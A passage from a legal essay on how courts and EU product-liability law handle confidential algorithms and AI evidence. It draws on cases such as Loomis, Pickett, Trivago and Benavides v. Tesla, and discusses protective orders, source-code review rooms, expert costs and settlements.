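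The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to drop the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement" (Verfassungsblog, *Anatomy of a Fall*, 2025). It issued the formal notice in October (European Commission, *Withdrawal of Commission Proposals*, 2025). In 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new AI liability rules, while centre-right members thought the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, 2026). For now, the applicant has to rely on national law and her data-protection rights, including the right to an explanation that the CJEU confirmed in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

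### Five cases about secret systems

No court has yet applied the new presumptions, but judges have dealt with secret software for years.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis wanted a new sentencing hearing because he could not find out how COMPAS had turned his answers and criminal record into a risk score. Its developer treated the method as a trade secret, and neither Loomis nor any of the judges saw it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court thought it was enough that he could check the facts that went into the score, and it upheld his sentence. According to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016), the court did require every future score to come with a warning that, among other cautions, the developer has not disclosed how the tool weighs its factors. A judge who reads this warning still can't tell how much to discount the score.

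Teachers in Houston did better when they challenged EVAAS, a program their school district used to rate them by their pupils' test results. The district could dismiss teachers with low scores, and the teachers wanted the equations and code to check the scores. According to Midpage, a legal research service, the district replied that it had given them general explanations, that the scores were only one factor, and that the developer's trade secrets could stay secret. The teachers' expert got more access during the lawsuit than an ordinary teacher would, but still could not reproduce the scores.

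In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the federal court let the teachers proceed with their claim that using scores from a secret system to fire them denied them a fair process. The judge suggested that the district could keep the developer's secrets if it stopped using the scores to fire people. The district later settled on roughly those terms. This solution is attractive when a public body uses a secret system, because the Constitution requires public bodies to treat people fairly, but it doesn't help someone already injured by a private company's product.

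In *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey murder case, prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that estimates how likely it is that a person contributed to a mixed DNA sample. The defence asked for its source code. The developer offered to let an expert read it under supervision, taking only handwritten notes, and wanted the expert to accept liability of $1 million if anything leaked. In 2021, an appeals court instead ordered disclosure under a protective order, so that the defence could examine the program before the trial judge decided whether it was reliable.

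In Australia, the consumer regulator sued the hotel comparison site Trivago for misleading people about its recommended offers. Experts for both sides analysed confidential information about the ranking algorithm. The Federal Court found in 2020 that the fees booking sites paid for clicks strongly influenced the ranking, and that a more expensive offer took the top position over a cheaper one in 66.8% of listings. Trivago lost its appeal and had to pay a A$44.7 million penalty. The court could explain publicly what was misleading without publishing the exact formula. This is probably the best example of a case decided on secret evidence, although a ranking algorithm is much easier to analyse than a language model.

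*Benavides v. Tesla* shows what can happen when the injured side doesn't know which records exist. In 2019 a Tesla with Autopilot on drove through a junction in Florida, killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her companion. The plaintiffs' lawyers asked for the car's crash data, which Tesla said it could not find. A hacker working with the plaintiffs' experts then recovered data from the car's computer showing that the car had sent Tesla a copy of the crash data within minutes of the crash. Tesla found the file on its servers and said it had made an honest mistake.

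The jury saw the recovered evidence in open court. In August 2025 it held Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67%, and awarded about $243 million against the company, including $200 million in punitive damages. The jury also heard about Tesla's design and marketing, so the recovered file can't explain the whole verdict, but the plaintiffs' reconstruction would have been weaker without it. Under the EU's rules, a court could presume a defect if a company withheld such a file, but only after someone showed that the company probably had it.

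### Protective orders, review rooms and court experts

In American lawsuits, a protective order sets out who may see confidential evidence and how they may use it. Anyone who breaks the order risks fines or other punishment. One order available through Docket Alarm, a court-records service, has three levels: confidential, restricted to lawyers, and restricted source code. At the second level, a company's lawyers and approved experts can study a competitor's records but may not show them to the company.

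Companies have a reason to put too much information in the higher confidentiality levels, but courts can resist this. In *Westlake Longview Corporation v. Eastman Chemical Co* (2025), the Business Court of Texas approved a lawyers-only category but held that the parties had not yet shown which information belonged in it.

For source code, the parties often agree on a review room. The company puts the code on a computer with no internet connection, usually at its lawyers' office. The other side's expert reads it there, takes notes, and can request printouts of a limited number of pages, but not the whole program.

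A review room works well for code that an expert can understand by reading. Experts can't understand a neural network by reading its weights, so a room for an AI case needs the surrounding software, a way to test altered inputs, and enough computing power to run the model. The room's owner also has a lot of control. In the *New York Times* lawsuit over OpenAI's training data, the newspaper's lawyers searched the data on machines that OpenAI provided. In November 2024, they told the court that OpenAI's engineers had accidentally erased some of their search results and that they had to redo much of the work. OpenAI disputed this account. Having an independent party host the room would avoid such disputes.

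Third, a court can appoint its own expert. Austria's law on trade secret disputes, in JUSLINE's *§ 26h UWG*, allows a court to show the secret only to this expert. The expert writes a summary without confidential details, and the court keeps the full findings in a separate file that the other side can't open. A Vienna court used an expert in a similar way in the *Dun & Bradstreet* case, to find out what the credit agency would have to explain.

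The injured person has to trust an expert whose reasoning she can't check. If he overlooks the cargo-bike tests, her lawyer may never know. Austrian law partly addresses this problem by letting the court order disclosure to her if a fair trial requires it.

German law gives the injured person more access. The bill applies the country's trade secret rules, under which a court can limit access to a few reliable people but must include the lawyers and at least one person from each side. So the cyclist herself could see the braking thresholds. Germany's chambers of commerce argue in DIHK's *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that companies need stronger protection, and call for closed proceedings. Their concern is stronger when the claimant works for a competitor than in a case like the cyclist's.

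Companies also have to ask for protection in time. Winston & Strawn's *Texas Appellate Court Holds That Trade Secret Exhibits Displayed Openly at Trial* (2019) describes a dispute between two software companies in which one showed its alleged secrets in open court and asked the judge to seal the exhibits after the trial. The appeals court ruled that the judge was wrong to seal them.

### Cost, leaks and settlements

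Confidentiality protections don't help someone who can't pay an expert to review the records. In *Pickett*, the developer said that TrueAllele had about 170,000 lines of code and that an expert could review about ten an hour. At that rate, a full review would take about 17,000 hours, or eight and a half years of full-time work, and would cost €3.4 million at €200 an hour.

Few cases need a review of every line. If 2,000 lines control the braking, reviewing them would take 200 hours and cost €40,000 at the same rates. This is far more realistic, but it is still two-thirds of the cyclist's claim, and in many European countries she would also have to pay the carmaker's costs if she lost. Testing the car may be cheaper than reading its code. The presumption for complex cases also saves her some expense, because she only has to show that a defect is likely.

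Injured people can also share the cost. The Directive allows someone to sue on behalf of several of them, and its preamble says that a court should be able to find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. One expert report could then support hundreds of claims. This would work better for cars with identical software than for a chatbot that its developer changes every few weeks.

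Confidential evidence does sometimes leak. In a patent case between Apple and Samsung, Samsung's outside lawyers failed to black out all the confidential licence terms in an expert report, so Samsung employees could read some of them. The court ordered the law firm to pay costs of about $2 million. The sanction probably made other firms more careful, but it could not undo the disclosure.

Settlements are harder to deal with because both sides may want one. Uber settled with relatives of the woman killed in Tempe less than two weeks after the crash, and the public knows what the software did because the NTSB investigated. In 2024, just before trial, Tesla settled on confidential terms a lawsuit over the death of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who was using Autopilot. The *Benavides* evidence became public partly because Tesla had rejected a $60 million settlement offer.

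The Directive will do little to change this. Countries must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission will collect them in a public database. But a case that settles produces no such judgment, and a first-instance judgment that nobody appeals doesn't have to be published.

Secrecy orders can also outlast their purpose. In a New York criminal case in 2016, a court let a defence expert examine the code of another DNA program, FST, under a secrecy order. He found that the program left some data out of its calculations, an omission the laboratory had not disclosed. The public could read the code only after ProPublica asked the judge in 2017 to lift the order. Other defendants whose cases relied on FST had good reason to want that information sooner.

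Judges and legislators can limit the harm caused by secrecy. Florida has a law against court orders and agreements that conceal a public hazard. In 2016 NHTSA recommended that protective orders and settlements expressly allow the parties to send it safety information. With such a clause, the cyclist could settle with the carmaker and still give the regulator the cargo-bike tests. The Directive contains no such rule, so a European court would have to write the exception into its own order.
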